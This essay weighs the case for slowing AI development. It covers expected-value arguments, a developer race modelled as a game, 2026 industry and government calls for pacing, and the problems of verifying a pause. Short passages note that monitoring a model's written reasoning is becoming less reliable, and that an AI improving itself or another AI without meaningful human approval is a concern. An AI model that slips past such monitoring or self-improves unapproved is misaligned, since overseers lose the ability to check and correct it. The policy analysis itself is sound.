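A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing. Suppose 99 people would otherwise live in the future for every person alive today, and a year's delay would not make those future people worse off. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk by 0.0075 percentage points, or about one in 13,000. A longer future would lower this threshold. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on a view that counts future people, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

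Some philosophers think it is no loss if possible people never exist. On their view, the original threshold of about 0.75 points is more accurate. Delay can also endanger future generations. If nuclear war or an engineered disease had a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay would protect future generations only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than 0.1 points. Concern for future generations therefore greatly strengthens the case for delay, but only if the delay makes AI safer.

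### When the benefits arrive slowly

If cures reach patients a fixed number of years after superintelligence, delaying superintelligence by a year still delays the cures by a year. The same number of people miss the cures as in the first example, though most of them would die later.

Preparation can change this by shortening the lag. The following example assumes cures would take ten years to reach patients without preparation and eight with it.

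| Plan | Superintelligence | Cures reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry, without preparing | year 0 | year 10 |
| Delay a year, without preparing | year 1 | year 11 |
| Delay a year and prepare | year 1 | year 9 |
| Hurry and prepare at the same time | year 0 | year 8 |

Hurrying and preparing at the same time would bring the cures soonest. Delaying to prepare would take longer, but would still bring them sooner than hurrying without preparation. The need to train trial staff or equip hospitals is therefore a poor reason to slow AI down. Slowing down makes more sense if dangers could arrive before people have built defences, or if alignment research cannot keep up, because a catastrophe could then prevent the cures from arriving at all.

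### A game between two developers

Even a developer who thinks that everyone should wait may decide to go ahead. Conitzer models this as a game in which two parties, A and B, which can be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. Starting brings a party a benefit of 1, but each start causes both parties an expected harm of r. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

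| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A waits | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 − r by starting. Both parties will therefore start if r is below 1. If r is also above 1/2, both end up worse off than if both had waited. For example, if r is 3/4, each party loses 1/2 when both start and gets 0 when both wait. A party that waits while the other starts loses 3/4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both than another they could have reached.

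If r is below 1/2, both parties start and both benefit. If r is above 1, neither starts, because starting would hurt a party more than it helped. So the two parties start against their shared interest only when r is between 1/2 and 1, where the harm is large but not large enough to deter either of them.

Conitzer also considers what happens if the second start adds no further risk. He imagines two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the walls can catch fire, one lit candle is enough to burn the house down. With r at 3/2, each neighbour loses 1/2 if both light candles and nothing if both refrain. But someone who refrains while the other lights a candle loses 3/2, because they take all the risk without the pleasure. Each neighbour therefore does best to do whatever the other does. Conitzer suggests that developers could slip into the bad outcome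 out of habit, having always raced when the technology was less dangerous.

The two versions need different agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by cheating, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. In the flammable house, neither wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other to wait, so reassurance could be enough. Conitzer thinks the real situation is probably somewhere between the two. But neither party knows r, and they may disagree about it. A developer who believes the harm is small will start, which could give a more cautious rival a reason to follow. Convincing evidence about the risk could therefore help as much as a treaty.

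### What AI companies asked for in 2026

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. It expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so, but thought a pause by one company would mostly just change who was in front. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had recently made its own safety rules much less restrictive.

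The following month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They made up only about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but many were senior.

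The statement asked for the ability to slow down later and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not call for a stop or a pause. This made it easier to sign but limits what anyone can infer from its support, since someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could still want the option.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September, calling for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. He also reported that one of OpenAI's main safeguards, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, was becoming less reliable. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until governments or other bodies required every developer to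 meet the same safety standards.

Pachocki also said the best argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. This argument is serious in software security, but it supports building defensive systems more than it supports accelerating everything. He said OpenAI was directing its research towards RSI because it saw no other way to stay at the forefront. A company can evidently doubt that faster progress is good for everyone and still pursue it, much as Conitzer's game predicts.

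*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that six days after Pachocki's essay appeared, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace and said that safety should come before growth, even at a cost.

### Visibility, steering and adaptation

Chan and colleagues propose three specific priorities for governments that want to be cautious. The first is visibility. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. This would help governments tell whether an intelligence explosion was likely or had already begun. Governments could also place independent auditors inside the companies, as the US nuclear regulator stations resident inspectors at power plants.

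The second priority is to develop ways to steer an intelligence explosion. A government could make further development conditional on good safety measures, or limit how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period. It could require companies to test automated researchers on isolated networks and prepare ways to stop particular computing jobs in an emergency. Countries could share incident reports and rehearse a crisis together, so that a sudden advance by one country would be less likely to start a war.

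The third priority is adaptation, which includes emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, safeguards on how governments use AI, and better defences against misuse. Chan and colleagues want this work to begin in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking.

They acknowledge that delaying progress has costs and that governments could abuse these powers. For example, a badly written law might let a government slow every company except one it favours. Visibility carries the least risk of this kind and would be useful to both sides, because the reports could show that drastic limits were unnecessary if RSI turned out to be slow and would give governments some warning if it was fast.

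### Those who want to stop, and those who refuse to slow down

Some people think these proposals are far too weak. AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety institute, criticised *Pacing the Frontier* for presenting a possible catastrophe as an ordinary engineering problem. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

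Others would limit only self-improvement. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and help. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. Approval is not much of a check if the person giving it doesn't understand the change.

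At the other extreme, some people reject any slowdown. thezvi describes opponents who call even preparing for an agreement "international tyranny", or who dismiss the whole effort as a product of greed or delusion. Bostrom, who favours a short pause at the right moment, gives better arguments against pausing. He argues that enforcing a pause might require a dangerous amount of government control, and that a pause could become permanent or push research into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies stopped training large models, AI might also advance in one dangerous jump when the pause ended.

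These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but some apply much less to a general slowdown. A limit on yearly progress, for example, would make the sudden jump smaller. The danger of government control is harder to remove, because an agreement without enforcement might restrain only honest developers.

### Would a slowdown work?

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would not stop. Amodei said in December that the United States should pause only if China did too, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He called the chances of this "very low" but said "we should try". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubted a halt would last and preferred measures such as national regulation, limits on chip exports, and restrictions on distillation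 (training one model on another's answers). Export limits don't require China's consent, but they might make China less willing to cooperate.

A leading developer could also slow down alone for as long as it stayed ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no treaty and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are only a few months apart, so the pause would not last long.

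Verifying a pause is also difficult. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Rivals can check one another, as they did under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but such arrangements took decades to build. An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

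The largest data centres are hard to hide. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. A longer slowdown would be harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers or run automated researchers, and an inspector might not be able to tell which they were doing. Software-driven self-improvement would make checking harder still, since it needs no new chips or buildings.

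Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, listed antitrust among the problems with coordinating a slowdown. A law that held every company to the same safety standard would largely avoid the problem, because companies would not need a private agreement with their rivals. Companies could also slow down independently, but they would have no assurance that others were doing the same.

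The moral objection to waiting is that it harms people whom faster progress could have helped. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from speed, while healthy young people lose less by waiting for better odds. An 85-year-old and a 20-year-old could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about how long to wait. This harm is a good reason to reject delays that add little safety, but it doesn't settle whether a particular delay is worth it, because an AI catastrophe would kill the old and the sick as well. Slowing frontier development also need not stop doctors and scientists from using the AI they already have.

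### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

California's and New York's new laws on advanced AI, like the European Union's code of practice, deal mainly with safety procedures and reporting, and don't limit the speed of AI research. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked the AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

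Companies have sometimes slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself. Such a pause is useful, but the company can end it whenever it likes.

International progress was slower. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting of the American and Chinese presidents. Nearly three months later, Amodei still described a joint pause as very unlikely.

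The laboratories' September commitments have also been harder to carry out than to announce, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned within days. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported on 8 December that the two companies agreed on measuring but not on the limit. Until they agree on a limit, each will have to decide for itself when to slow down, knowing that the other may carry on.
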